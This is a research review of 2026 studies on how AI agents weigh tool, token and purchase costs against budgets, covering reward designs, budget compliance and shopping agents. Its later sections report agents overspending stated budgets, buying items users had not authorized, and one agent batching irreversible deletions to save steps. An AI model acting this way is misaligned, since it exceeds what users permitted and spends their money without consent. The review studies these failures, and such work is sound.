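INTENT does its arithmetic in the harness, whereas *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) gives the agent probabilities for the things it doesn't know and lets it weigh gathering more information against the cost. The tests used Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The cost in these tasks is a discount on the reward for a right answer, which is multiplied by a number below 1 each time the agent gathers information.

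The simplest task has three boxes, one of which holds a prize. The agent can commit to a box or check one first, but each check multiplies the reward by a discount factor. Suppose the boxes have a 4, 68 and 28 percent chance of holding the prize. If the discount factor is 0.9, checking the likeliest box first has an expected reward of 0.87, compared with 0.68 for committing to it immediately. If the factor is 0.2, the expected reward for checking first is only 0.19. The best rule is to commit once any box's chance of holding the prize exceeds the discount factor. The table shows how often the model played optimally in 100 such games.

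| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Without the probabilities | 11% | 23% |
| With the probabilities | 20% | 94% |

The large improvement required both the information and reasoning, as it did for Qwen3.5-9B in the tests by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju. But even a perfect reasoner couldn't reliably find the best move without knowing the chances, so the 23 percent isn't evidence of poor reasoning.

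Real tasks don't come with probabilities, so someone has to estimate them. In the second task, the model answered 1,000 factual questions and could look up documents once for each. It was right 22.6 percent of the time when it never looked anything up and 57.8 percent when it always did. At a discount of 0.5, a lookup is worth about 0.29, so the model should answer from memory only when its chance of being right is above that.

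The model judged that chance poorly. Its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 62 percentage points on average. Ding and colleagues fitted a correction on other questions, which reduced the gap to 3 points. This correction needs only the model's stated confidence, while the classifier that Wu and colleagues trained needs the model's hidden states. Given the corrected figures, the model looked things up more often when lookups were cheaper, but its average reward rose only from 0.283 to 0.293.

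The third task was to write code that loads a data file in an unknown format. The agent could test one feature of the format, such as the character that separates columns, or run its code and see whether it worked. The file's name gave hints about the format, and a tiny program trained on such names turned those hints into probabilities. Without the probabilities, the agent always tested a feature first, whatever the costs, even after training that rewarded it for keeping costs low. When it had the same training and was also given the probabilities, it adjusted to the costs, and its average reward rose from 0.259 to 0.268.

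A fixed policy of running the code before any tests, given the same probabilities, did about as well at three of the four cost settings. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having good estimates rather than from weighing them against the cost. When Ding and colleagues supplied wrong probabilities with 95 percent confidence, the reward fell to 0.203, well below that of the trained agent with no probabilities.

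### Why a good ranking doesn't say when to stop

Many harnesses rank tools by how relevant they look to a task. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies how far down the ranking a harness should go when every tool has a cost.

Ranking tools by relevance ignores their cost. Suppose one tool has an expected value of 0.8 and costs 4 units, another has an expected value of 0.5 and costs 1 unit, and each unit of cost subtracts 0.3 from a tool's value. The first tool then has a net value of −0.4 and the second +0.2. Only the second is worth calling, but a rule based on relevance alone can't choose it without also choosing the first.

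A tool may also be useless without others that go with it. For example, a task might need the first and third of four tools that cost 0.12 each. Having both is worth 1, and having only one is worth nothing.

| Tools bought so far | Payoff from stopping | Best payoff from continuing | Difference | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.64 | −0.64 | Continue |
| 1 | −0.12 | 0.64 | −0.76 | Continue |
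| 2 | −0.24 | 0.64 | −0.88 | Continue |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.52 | +0.12 | Stop |

A rule that added a tool only if its immediate benefit covered its cost would never add the first one, because that tool achieves nothing alone. Feng and colleagues calculate these differences for past tasks where they know which tools were necessary. They then train a simple classifier to choose between stopping and continuing, based on the tools' scores and costs and the position in the list. Larger differences count for more in training. In this example, stopping after two tools loses 0.88 and adding an unnecessary fourth loses 0.12, so the classifier learns more strongly to avoid stopping too early.

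Their main test used 67 customer-service tasks with seven lookup tools. With equal tool prices, the learned rule had an average payoff of 0.400. A rule that predicted whether the tools chosen so far were sufficient got 0.352, and perfect stopping would have got 0.513. A simple cutoff on the relevance score got 0.376, but 67 tasks are too few to distinguish this from the learned rule's result. The learned rule's advantage was clearer when costs mattered more. But on a set of telecom tasks with unequal prices, its payoff was −0.001, so calling no tools would have done as well.

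On the customer-service tasks, the learned rule gave an agent running on qwen-plus an average of 4.4 of the seven tools, a 37 percent reduction in available tools. The agent succeeded 67 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent when it had all seven, a difference that could be chance. If the operator pays per call, the saving in money could be much smaller than 37 percent, because removing a tool that the agent never calls saves little.

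The rule chooses the tools before any of them runs, so it can't add another after a disappointing result. It also depends on accurate records of which tools past tasks required. It still did better than the simpler method when about 5 percent of those records contained errors, but did worse when 10 percent did.

### When deciding costs more than it saves

These methods save on tools by using more computation, which also costs money. INTENT used about three times as many tokens as the prompted agent, and those tokens did not count toward the 50-credit budget. With GPT-4.1 mini, it saved an average of 18.5 credits per task. This saves money overall only if the avoided tool calls would have cost more than the extra tokens, as with premium databases.

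*SearchHorizonBench* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) reports a case where checking wasn't worthwhile. A DeepSeek model first answered each question twice without searching, and skipped the search only when the two answers agreed, which happened 65 percent of the time. Compared with searching every time, this saved 3,451 tokens per question, but the two trial answers used 2,210, leaving a net saving of 1,241. Accuracy fell by 1.87 percentage points.

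Ning and colleagues weigh the saving against the lost accuracy in an example where a million tokens cost $1 and a right answer is worth 20 cents. At those values, the net saving is worth 0.62 points of accuracy, so the rule loses 1.25 points overall. Most of that loss comes from the cost of the trial answers. Without that cost, the saving would be worth 1.73 points, almost enough to cover the lost accuracy.

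The published averages also allow a comparison with never searching.

| Policy | Right answers | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Never search | about 66% | about 1,100 |
| Search if two trial answers disagree | about 70% | about 6,400 |
| Always search | about 72% | about 7,600 |

By these figures, searching on a random four fifths of the questions would use as many tokens as the two-answer rule and answer slightly more questions correctly. The model wasted some tokens unnecessarily by generating a third answer after two trial answers agreed, instead of returning the one it had. Reusing that answer would have saved roughly another 700 tokens per question, enough to make the rule perform about as well as random choice.

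A better signal is hard to find. The benefit of searching varied widely between questions, but the predictors that Ning and colleagues trained on earlier results explained less than 2 percent of that variation. To estimate the value of a good signal, they let a selector see the results of two runs with a search and two without, and did not charge it for those runs. The selector gained 2.49 points over the best fixed policy, but at the prices above, the four runs would have taken about 8.7 points off its score. Signals taken from a model's hidden states, as in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, require much less extra computation because the model computes those states anyway.

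An older approach to this problem treats deciding as an action that itself uses resources. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) traces this idea to 1991 work by Russell and Wefald. More information has no value if it can't change the decision. Suppose option A is worth 0.70, and option B is equally likely to be worth 0.40 or 0.80. An agent that finds out B's value will switch to B half the time and gain 0.10 when it does, so it is worth giving up as much as 0.05 to find out. If A is worth 0.85, finding out is worth nothing, because A is better either way.

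*Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* (Fisch, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to choosing which model should answer a question, a simpler problem than choosing an agent's next call. The system starts with low-cost estimates of how well each model will do and can get better ones at extra cost. On math problems, for example, it gets the better estimate by reading the first 20 tokens of a model's reasoning. The table shows the average loss (lower is better), which combines the shortfall from the best choice in hindsight with the cost of the estimates.

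| Task | Never pay for better estimates | Always pay | Pay only when worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math problems, two models | 0.117 | 0.128 | 0.105 |
| Factual questions, three models | 0.150 | 0.141 | 0.118 |
| Mixed questions, over 100 models | 0.393 | 2.356 | 0.386 |

Getting better estimates selectively had the lowest loss on all three, though with over 100 models it was barely better than never getting them. A simpler rule, which got better estimates only when the leading options looked close, matched it on the math problems and did nearly as well on the mixed questions. But that rule needed a limit on how many estimates to get, and Fisch and colleagues took the limit from the more elaborate method's results.

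## Training agents to keep to a budget on their own

The methods in the previous section mostly leave the model unchanged and do the budget calculations outside it. Training can change the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same task several times, a program scores each attempt, and an update makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. The usual score is 1 for solving the task and 0 for failing. With this score, if one more search would raise an agent's chance of being right from 70 to 71 percent, searching again gives a higher expected score than answering now.

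- Answer now: 0.70 × 1 = 0.70
- Search first: 0.71 × 1 = 0.71

Searching has the higher expected reward whether it costs a cent or a thousand dollars, because the calculation leaves out the price. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) points out that a useless search doesn't lower the reward either. If each search subtracted 0.03, the expected reward for searching would be 0.68, and the agent would do better to answer without searching.

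In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's rounds of tool calls rose from 2.2 to 6.8 during training that rewarded only correctness. Some of the extra calls may have helped, but the trained models also exceeded an upper estimate of how many calls a correct answer should take.

Ordinary training also seems to build skills that need a generous turn limit. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that with few turns, trained models lost much of their advantage over untrained ones and did worse on some tasks. They compared Qwen3-4B before and after training in the same coding situations. The trained version made the better next move in only 46.8 percent of them, but in 67.3 percent of those that followed a mistake. Recovering from mistakes is useful, but it uses up turns. Varying the turn limit during training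 raised success across limits.

### Rewards for making fewer calls

One early approach trained models on worked examples instead of rewards. In *SMART*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o break questions into steps, label each step by whether it needed a tool, and explain the label. They then trained Llama and Mistral models on the results. Tool use fell by 24 percent on average and performance rose by 37 percent, but the two figures come largely from different tasks. The models made fewer calls on math problems and factual questions. Most of the performance gain came on vague requests, where the agent should ask the user for details, and four of the five models made more calls on those.

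Needless calls also remained. On grade-school math, Llama 3.1 8B used a tool it didn't need on 37.8 percent of all questions, down from 66.2 percent. On harder math problems, the rate fell only from 35.6 to 35.2 percent.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, put the number of calls into the reward. Their method, OTC, multiplies the usual score by

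cos(πm / (2m + c))

where m is the number of calls and c is the maximum allowed, four in the search tests. A right answer earns 1 with no searches, 0.87 with one, 0.71 with two and 0.50 with four. A wrong answer earns nothing, however few searches it took. When Wang and colleagues tried adding a bonus for thrift instead of multiplying, the model earned more by making fewer calls and getting the answer wrong.

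Another version of OTC compares the number of calls in each attempt with the fewest that any right answer to the same question has needed so far. If the fewest so far is one search, a right answer that uses three earns 0.71. The table compares OTC with ordinary training. OTC uses the cosine formula for the factual questions and this second version for the math problems, where the tool runs code.

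| Model and task | Calls, ordinary | Calls, OTC | Right answers, ordinary | Right answers, OTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, factual questions | 3.28 | 1.04 | 44.9% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, factual questions | 1.74 | 1.01 | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, competition math | 2.1 | 0.7 | 36.7% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, competition math | 2.2 | 1.1 | 23.3% | 20.0% |

The 7B search agent made two thirds fewer searches with almost no loss of accuracy. The 3B agent lost about five points, but gained four with the comparison version. The reward may not fully explain these results, because Wang and colleagues also added an instruction to the search agents' prompt to make every search count. They did not change the math agents' prompt, and those agents still made 41 to 67 percent fewer calls.

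*AdaTIR* (2026) reports larger losses from a re-test of OTC on Qwen2.5-1.5B, including a 14.2 percent drop in exactly correct answers. However, *AdaTIR* proposes a competing method, and its test allowed only one call per question and used a reconstruction of OTC, whose code isn't public. Still, a plausible reason for such losses is that a strong penalty early in training can discourage a model from trying tools at all, so it never learns when they help, a risk described in *Learning When Not to Act* (2026).

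Even when it works, a fixed penalty teaches an agent only one standard for when a search is worthwhile. An agent that loses 0.03 per search learns to run any search that raises its chance of success by more than three percentage points. A user whose budget covers two searches needs a much stricter rule than one whose budget covers 20, but the agent cannot tell which budget it has. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) partly addresses this by scaling the allowance to the task. A task whose reference solution has four calls gets an allowance of six, and only calls beyond that lower the reward. This allowance still does not account for the user's budget.

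### Rewards that depend on the stated budget

To follow a changing budget, an agent has to see the budget and be trained with a reward that depends on it. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, by Lamb, Golinski and colleagues at Apple and the University of Oxford, compares ten ways of doing this. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters in two simulated environments. In AppWorld, the agent writes Python code that calls apps to do errands such as managing a user's music or payments. In BabyAI, it moves through a grid and sees only the area in front of it.

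Each AppWorld budget limited steps, app calls or tokens, and each BabyAI budget limited turns. A step is one block of code, however many calls it contains. The token budgets counted only the tokens the agent wrote, not those it reread from its history. Lamb and colleagues trained a separate agent for each combination of environment, resource and model size, and each agent practiced with six budgets.

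The prompt gave the total budget, advice on saving that resource, and an instruction to solve the task strictly within the limit. The web-search and code-repair experiments described earlier had no such instruction in their main tests. The harness showed the remaining balance after every turn.

In the formulas below, R is 1 if the agent solves the task and 0 if it doesn't, c is its spending divided by the budget, and x is its overspending divided by the budget, or 0 if it stays within budget. P is a penalty for going over budget by any amount, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The middle columns apply each formula to a budget of 20 steps.

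| Reward | Formula | Solved in 10 steps | Solved in 30 | Failed after 30 | Average shortfall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | R − ½·min(x, 1) − P | 1 | 0.25 to 0.75 | −0.75 to −0.25 | 2.9 |
| Gate | R within budget, 0 over it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Linear-Cost | R − min(c/2, 1) | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 3.8 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | R + 1 − 2σ(2x) | 1 | 0.54 | −0.46 | 3.8 |
| Sigmoid | R − σ(2(c − 1)) | 0.73 | 0.27 | −0.73 | 4.3 |
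| Exp-Mag | R·e^(−2x) | 1 | 0.37 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Gate-Neg | R within budget, −1 over it | 1 | −1 | −1 | 6.0 |
| Rate | R − P | 1 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 | 7.5 |
| Trunc | R, with a cut-off at the budget | 1 | 0 (stopped at 20) | 0 (stopped at 20) | 7.6 |
| Linear-Mag | R − ½·min(x, 1) | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 14.0 |

The last column shows how far each reward's success rate within budget fell below the best reward's at the same budget, averaged over all experiments. Each training budget has its own P, which rises when more than 5 percent of attempts overspend and falls when fewer do. P can rise as high as 1 under Rate and ½ under Dual.

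Linear-Mag did worst, probably because its penalty is too mild. Solving the task at twice the budget still earns 0.5, while stopping on time without a solution earns nothing. Dual also penalizes going over budget by any amount. Its two penalties complement each other because the model learns only from differences in reward between attempts at the same task. If every attempt fails and goes over budget, Gate gives them all 0 and Rate subtracts the same P from each, so neither gives the model anything to learn from. Dual still subtracts 0.4 more from an attempt that took 38 steps than from one that took 22.

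Gate beat Trunc even though neither rewards a success that comes after the budget has run out. Trunc stops the attempt at that point, so the agent never trains on what it does after overspending. Gate lets the attempt continue, and when another attempt at the same task succeeds within budget, training discourages the actions the agent took after overspending.

The smaller gaps in the table are weak evidence about which reward is best, since most come from a single training run per setting. When Lamb and colleagues repeated the training with Linear-Mag, the success rate varied by about ten points at medium budgets.

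### Natural compliance

Lamb and colleagues define *natural compliance* as the share of runs that finish within the stated budget when nothing cuts them off, whether or not the agent solves the task. They ran each of 168 new AppWorld tasks four times at every budget. If an agent overspent, its code kept working, and the next message showed a balance of zero and the amount overspent. A run ended when the agent called a function that marks the task complete or reached a limit of 40 turns for the 9B model and 50 for the 4B model.

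This tests restraint more directly than the earlier experiments without a cut-off, where the repair agents had no sensible way to stop and the agents in the BOTTLED follow-up presumably still expected the harness to stop them. The agents here could stop at any time, and all but the Trunc agents had gone over budget during training without losing access to their tools. BabyAI is a weaker test of restraint because it has no function for giving up. A run there normally ends only when the agent completes its mission or reaches 50 turns, so compliance measures little beyond success.

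The untrained models did poorly even though they were given the same budget, balance and advice. With 36 steps, the largest step budget in the tests, the 9B model solved only 37 percent of the tasks within budget, and the 4B model 19 percent. At every token budget, the 9B model stayed within budget in fewer than half its runs. Standard training, which rewarded only success, raised the success rate but left compliance weak. The better budget-based rewards improved on both, and at large budgets they led to similar success rates. No reward produced perfect compliance across all budgets and settings.

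Gate-Neg generally had the highest compliance, but it solved fewer tasks within budget than several other rewards. Suppose an agent can either give up or try something that has a probability p of finishing the task within budget and otherwise exceeds the budget. Under Gate, trying earns p on average and giving up earns zero, so the agent should always try. Under Gate-Neg, trying earns p − (1 − p) on average, so the agent should give up whenever p is below one half. Whether giving up at those odds is a fault depends on how much the user minds an overrun.

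Spending under different budgets suggests that high compliance doesn't come only from agents becoming faster. The agents with standard training spent about the same whatever the stated budget. Under step and token budgets, the agents with budget-based rewards showed budget conditioning, generally spending more when they had more, and more on difficult tasks. Under budgets for app calls, they spent much more on difficult tasks, but their spending changed little with the budget. They may have had less room to economize, because looking up how an app works also counted as a call.

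The advice for step budgets was to put several calls into one block of code. Agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual also made more calls per step when the budget was tighter, averaging about 1.9 with 10 steps and 1.5 to 1.6 with 32. These averages cover only runs that finished within budget, which favors runs with more calls per step when the budget is tight. But agents with standard training, counted the same way, stayed at about one call per step. The untrained model averaged 1.45 with a budget of 15 steps, so standard training appears to have made the model waste more steps.

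Combining calls also has a drawback. In one training run, an agent with two steps left put several deletions into a single block. The AppWorld prompt instructs the agent to write small pieces of code and to check that everything works before making an irreversible change, but a tight step budget gives the agent a reason to do less of both.

### New budgets and new tasks

Lamb and colleagues tested many of the agents at budgets they hadn't practiced with. These are the budgets for the 9B model.

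| Resource | Budgets in training | New budgets in between | New budgets outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 10, 15, 18, 22, 25, 29 | 12, 20, 27 | 4, 8, 32, 36 |
| App calls | 10, 15, 18, 22, 26, 29 | 12, 20, 24 | 6, 32, 36 |
| Tokens | 896 to 3,904 | 1,152 to 3,520 | none |
| BabyAI turns | 5, 7, 11, 16, 23, 34 | none | none |

The agents with the better rewards kept their advantage in both success and compliance at the new budgets, so they hadn't just memorized a routine for each of the six training budgets. But the range of budgets is narrow, and an agent that handles 36 steps after training on 29 might not handle 300.

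The restraint also carried over to new tasks, though this test covered only step budgets. One set had 417 harder AppWorld tasks, some with apps the agents had never used. The other, ASTRA, had 3,116 scenarios involving email, calendars, messages and contacts, with budgets of 2 to 14 steps. On both sets, the agents trained with the better rewards generally kept to the budget more often and solved more tasks within it than the untrained agents and those with standard training. The training transferred better than it did for Lin and colleagues, who trained small models to forecast costs. But Lamb and colleagues had adapted ASTRA to use the same Python interface and nearly the same instructions as AppWorld, so the agents didn't have to learn a new way of working.

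The experiments didn't include longer tasks. An agent that learned to finish within 29 steps has had no practice at spreading a budget over hundreds of tool calls. It also hasn't had to manage two resources at once, such as tokens and money, or a budget that changes partway through.

They also didn't test the trained agents without the budget message. Every agent saw the total, the advice and an exact balance in every run, so it isn't clear which of these their restraint depends on. An agent that relies on the balance might overspend if the harness stated the budget only at the start, or if the balance left out some spending, as Codex's request log did in the case of the $453 bill.

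## Spending a user's money on purchases

In most of the experiments so far, the budget limited the agent's own work, but a shopping agent spends the user's money on things the user will keep. It seems to respect a price limit when deciding whether to buy a single item far more reliably than agents respect limits on searches or tokens.

### One item and one limit

*Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) tested when agents buy without asking, using sixteen models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Alibaba that ranged from GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The cases draw on real reviews by 15 fashion shoppers, each with a recurring complaint such as poor fit, and five more cases draw on hotel reviews. The agent sees one item on a card with labeled fields. The entries below are invented.

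| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| User's history | Complained in two reviews that shoes were too narrow |
| Request | Sneakers in size 8, plus an instruction about when to ask |
| Product | Canvas sneakers, $60 |
| Match to general taste | Strong |
| Information on the user's concern | Buyers with wide feet report plenty of room |
| Return policy | Returnable within 30 days |
| Price compared with the user's limit | $60, with a limit of $100 |
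| Availability | In stock |

The agent can recommend the item, shortlist it, add it to the cart, check out or pay. It can also look for more information, ask the user or stop. Shimizu and colleagues count adding to the cart, checking out and paying as buying. In 97 percent of those cases the agent went as far as checkout or payment, though it spent no real money.

They varied the instruction across five levels of autonomy. The last column shows how often the models bought a fashion item when everything on the card was favorable and the price was 60 percent of the limit.

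| Level | Instruction | Bought |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buy only if confident, and ask if there is any doubt | 34% |
| 2 | Buy if the item clearly fits, and ask when unsure | 63% |
| 3 | Complete the purchase of a suitable item | 94% |
| 4 | Buy the best match without asking if it looks suitable | 97% |
| 5 | Just buy the best match and don't ask | 97% |

Shimizu and colleagues then changed only the price, with a limit of $100. At levels 3 to 5, the models bought the item 91 to 99 percent of the time when it cost $12, $35, $60 or $90, and no model's purchase rate fell reliably as the price rose within that range. At $120, they bought it 0.4 percent of the time. Qwen3-Next-80B and two Llama 4 models, which had bought it every time below the limit, never bought it at $120.

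For items below the limit, price affected the models' purchases only when the instruction was cautious. At level 2, the models bought fashion items 72 percent of the time when the price was 12 percent of the limit, 63 percent of the time when it was 60 percent of the limit, and 49 percent of the time when it was 90 percent of the limit. None of the five instructions mentions price, so the models seem to have treated a higher price as a reason to check with the user when told to ask if unsure.

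Shimizu and colleagues added the price above the limit after their main experiment, but the effect is too large for that to matter much. More importantly, they tested no price just above the limit, so their results don't show what an agent would do with a $99 item that costs another $8 to ship. Manifund's *delegated ai payment safety benchmark*, a funding proposal with no results yet, suggests testing this kind of purchase, where the listed price is under the limit but shipping and taxes take the total over it.

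### Ignoring price below the limit

An agent that buys as readily at $90 as at $12 may be acting reasonably, because the card offers one item, the user has set a limit, and the agent has no other use for the money it saves. The web-search agents were in a similar position when the budget covered a search on every question.

Some of the same models respond strongly to price when they have a choice. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, asked models which of two identical products they would recommend, and raised the price of one. GPT-4o recommended the more expensive product 2 percent of the time when it cost 2 percent more. Llama 3.3 70B did so 30 percent of the time when it cost 2 percent more and never when it cost 10 percent more. Both models had ignored price below the limit in the single-item test, even though this comparison shows they can respond to it. Two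 small models, Nova Micro and Llama 3.1 8B, barely responded to price even when one product cost 80 percent more.

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found that once one option was clearly cheaper, cutting its price further changed the agents' choices only modestly.

Sellers can also weaken a model's preference for the cheaper product. Buecheler and colleagues added a sentence to the description of one pair of headphones, calling it a best-seller chosen by over 10,000 customers. GPT-4o then recommended that pair at least half the time until it cost about 13 percent more than an otherwise identical pair. For Claude Sonnet, the figure was about 2 percent. Popularity may be useful information, so paying more for a popular product isn't always a mistake. But a user who wanted the cheapest suitable headphones could pay GPT-4o's full 13 percent premium, or $13 on a $100 pair, because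 of the seller's claim.

### A limit is not permission to buy

Staying under the limit also doesn't mean the user would approve the purchase. Shimizu and colleagues asked 15 people, including two of the paper's authors, to imagine being the shopper and say how far they would let the agent go. For the fully favorable items, priced at 60 percent of the limit, participants declined to let the agent buy automatically in 37 of 63 answers. In most of those, they wanted it to confirm with them first. When only the price varied, participants agreed with each other about as often as chance would predict, so they shared no standard for how an agent should respond to a price below the limit.

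The models showed restraint at the limit, but they weren't cautious in general. They bought 89 percent of the time when the card described the item as a poor match for the user's taste. At level 5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3-Next-80B always bought an item that was low in stock, even though the card had no information about the user's main concern.

More explicit rules helped. Shimizu and colleagues turned each person's answers into a short list of rules, such as asking first when an item can't be returned, and added it to the prompt. In cases where that person had not authorized an automatic purchase, the models bought 39 to 87 percent of the time without the rules and 11 to 48 percent with them. This is some evidence that an instruction to ask before spending would prevent some, but not all, unwanted bills like those described earlier. But the test was fairly easy because the rules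 came from that person's answers to the same cases.

### Why this limit may hold when others fail

The card shows the price and the limit together in a labeled field, so the agent makes one decision by comparing them and has no earlier spending to add up. Agents in the web-search experiment failed to control their spending when they had to work out how much was left. A plausible hypothesis is that current models can respect a limit on one purchase but often fail to keep a running total within a limit.

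The need to add up earlier spending can't be the whole explanation, though. In the INTENT experiments, GPT-4.1 mini saw the price of every call and its exact remaining balance, yet it still went over budget on about a third of the tasks. In the shopping test, the same model almost always stopped at the limit. The two tests differ in several other ways:

- A shopping agent that declines an item has lost nothing, while an agent that stops halfway through a research task wastes what it has already spent.
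- The shopping card has a field for the comparison itself, while the research agent had to match a price in a list of tools with a balance elsewhere in its prompt.
- The shopping agent chooses among a few named actions, including stopping and asking the user.

An experiment could separate these explanations by having an agent buy four items of camping gear at $60 each, with a total limit of $200. After three purchases, the agent would have $20 left, so the fourth item would cost less than the total limit but more than the remaining money.

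| What the agent sees at the last decision | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Three earlier purchases, a $60 item and a total limit of $200 | Whether the agent adds up its spending |
| The same purchases and item, with a field showing $20 left | Whether a labeled balance is enough |
| No earlier purchases, a $60 item and a limit of $20 | Whether the agent respects a simple ceiling |

If agents overspend only when they have to add up the purchases themselves, the problem is keeping a running total. If they also overspend when the card shows $20 left, but not when the item is the only purchase, the more likely cause is a tendency to finish the job despite the budget. Repeating the test without the labeled field would show how much the result depends on the card's layout.

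*MemoryArena* (2026), a benchmark for agents' memory, has tasks that could serve as a starting point. In one, an agent buys skin-care products in a fixed order. The products must be compatible and cost no more than $220 in total, and the agent should prefer those with the highest ratings. Showing the agent its remaining balance in some runs but not others would test much of the hypothesis.

### Adding up a basket

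*ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tests purchases that do require arithmetic. The researchers, from the Chinese retailer JD.com, wrote 291 requests for several items that belong together, such as a phone with accessories or a meal for a group. The agent, which has a calculator, must search a saved catalog of more than four million products and recommend a basket and the best combination from five or six coupons. The budget applies to the final price, including discounts and delivery.

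In one example from the paper, a basket of goods is priced at 150 yuan. One coupon takes off 20 yuan if the goods cost at least 120, and another takes off 10 percent, up to 20 yuan. The agent's prompt requires it to apply the fixed discount first. Suppose the user has set a cap of 120 yuan.

| Step | Correct order | Percentage first |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | 150 | 150 |
| Fixed discount | −20 | −20 |
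| Percentage discount | −13 (10% of 130) | −15 (10% of 150) |
| Delivery | +5 | +5 |
| Final price | 122 | 120 |

An agent that applies the percentage discount first will conclude that the basket is exactly at the cap, when it's actually two yuan over. An agent that forgets the delivery fee will get a total of 117 yuan and also conclude that the basket fits. Real tasks are harder because some coupons cover only certain products and others can't be combined.

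Li and colleagues set each budget by finding a suitable basket, calculating its lowest possible price and allowing about 15 percent on either side. For a basket that cost 298.14 yuan, the range was 250 to 350 yuan after rounding. They stated the budget in one of three ways in each task. The last column covers eleven models, each tested with reasoning on and off.

| Example wording | Accepted price | Answers that complied |
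|---|---|---|
| No more than 350 yuan | Up to 350 | 85% |
| Between 250 and 350 yuan | 250 to 350 | 87% |
| Around 300 yuan | 250 to 350 | 49% |

The low figure for approximate targets comes mostly from agents spending too little. For these targets, 36 percent of answers were below the accepted range, so at most 15 percent were above it, about the same share as went over a cap. The agents could find baskets at the right price, since they did well when the request stated both ends of the range. They seem to have read "around 300 yuan" as a maximum.

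Whether that is a mistake depends on the user. Li and colleagues surveyed 35 people, who typically accepted prices from 17 percent below to 13 percent above an approximate target. But the survey asked about prices, and some of them might have happily paid less for a basket that met all their needs. The requests also asked for the coupons that would save the most money, which may have encouraged the agents to keep the whole basket cheap. The results for caps are more useful for judging overspending.

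### Reasoning and calculator use

The models varied considerably in how often they met the budget. These figures cover all three kinds of wording, so baskets that were too cheap count as failures.

| Model | Within budget, reasoning on | Reasoning off | Calculator calls per task, reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.3% | 82.8% | 1.9 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.3% | 61.9% | 1.9 | 1.3 |
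| GLM-5.2 | 83.5% | 78.4% | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.8% | 65.6% | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.4% | 82.5% | 1.3 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.1% | 73.5% | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.7% | 72.5% | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9% | 78.0% | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 72.9% | 53.6% | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| MiniMax M3 | 66.3% | 58.8% | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 63.2% | 74.6% | 1.2 | 4.2 |

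Reasoning helped eight of the eleven models, and GPT-5.5 most of all. Without it, GPT-5.5 used the calculator less than any other model and found the best coupons for its basket 39.2 percent of the time, compared with 94.2 percent when it reasoned. Qwen3.6-27B did worse with reasoning. It made far fewer calculator calls and more arithmetic errors, which Li and colleagues suggest came from relying on its own calculations.

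An agent can stay within budget and still get the purchase wrong. GPT-5.5 with reasoning had the highest overall success rate, but only 61.2 percent of its answers had suitable products, the best coupons, a price in the accepted range and a clear, accurate explanation.

The agents broke a cap in up to 15 percent of these tasks, compared with less than 1 percent when they judged a single item priced above its limit. This is weak support for the hypothesis that keeping a total under a cap is harder than checking one price against a limit, because the basket agents also had to find products and apply coupons, and a few answers counted as failures because they contained no basket. These agents also recommended the whole basket at once, so they could check the total and swap an item before committing to anything, unlike an agent that pays for one item at a time.

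### Seven pieces of furniture for $1,000

*Position* (Jiang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that chose items one at a time. The user wanted a bed frame, mattress, desk, chair, floor lamp, air purifier and carpet for no more than $1,000 in total. The agent was supposed to find three candidates for each and choose the combination with the highest overall rating. Instead, it clicked through web pages and picked items until it had passed $1,000, then stopped with some categories still empty. It had skipped cheaper products that would have fit the budget.

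This agent reacted to the limit only after exceeding it. By then, the remaining budget couldn't cover the missing items, and the fix was to replace an item it had already chosen. With an accurate total, the agent would have known when to stop, but not how much to spend on the bed frame to leave enough for the rest.

Jiang and colleagues compared it with an agent that used what they call typed actions. These are functions, such as one that adds a product to a cart, that return prices and other information in a fixed format. That agent wrote a short program to add up the price and rating of each possible combination and keep the best one within $1,000. Three candidates in each of seven categories give 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations, which a program can check almost instantly.

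This is a single comparison by researchers arguing for typed actions, so it can't show how often browsing agents fail this way. The agents differed in both how they used websites and how they chose the furniture, so a browsing agent that copied the prices into a program before choosing might have done just as well.

### Payment permissions that don't track the total

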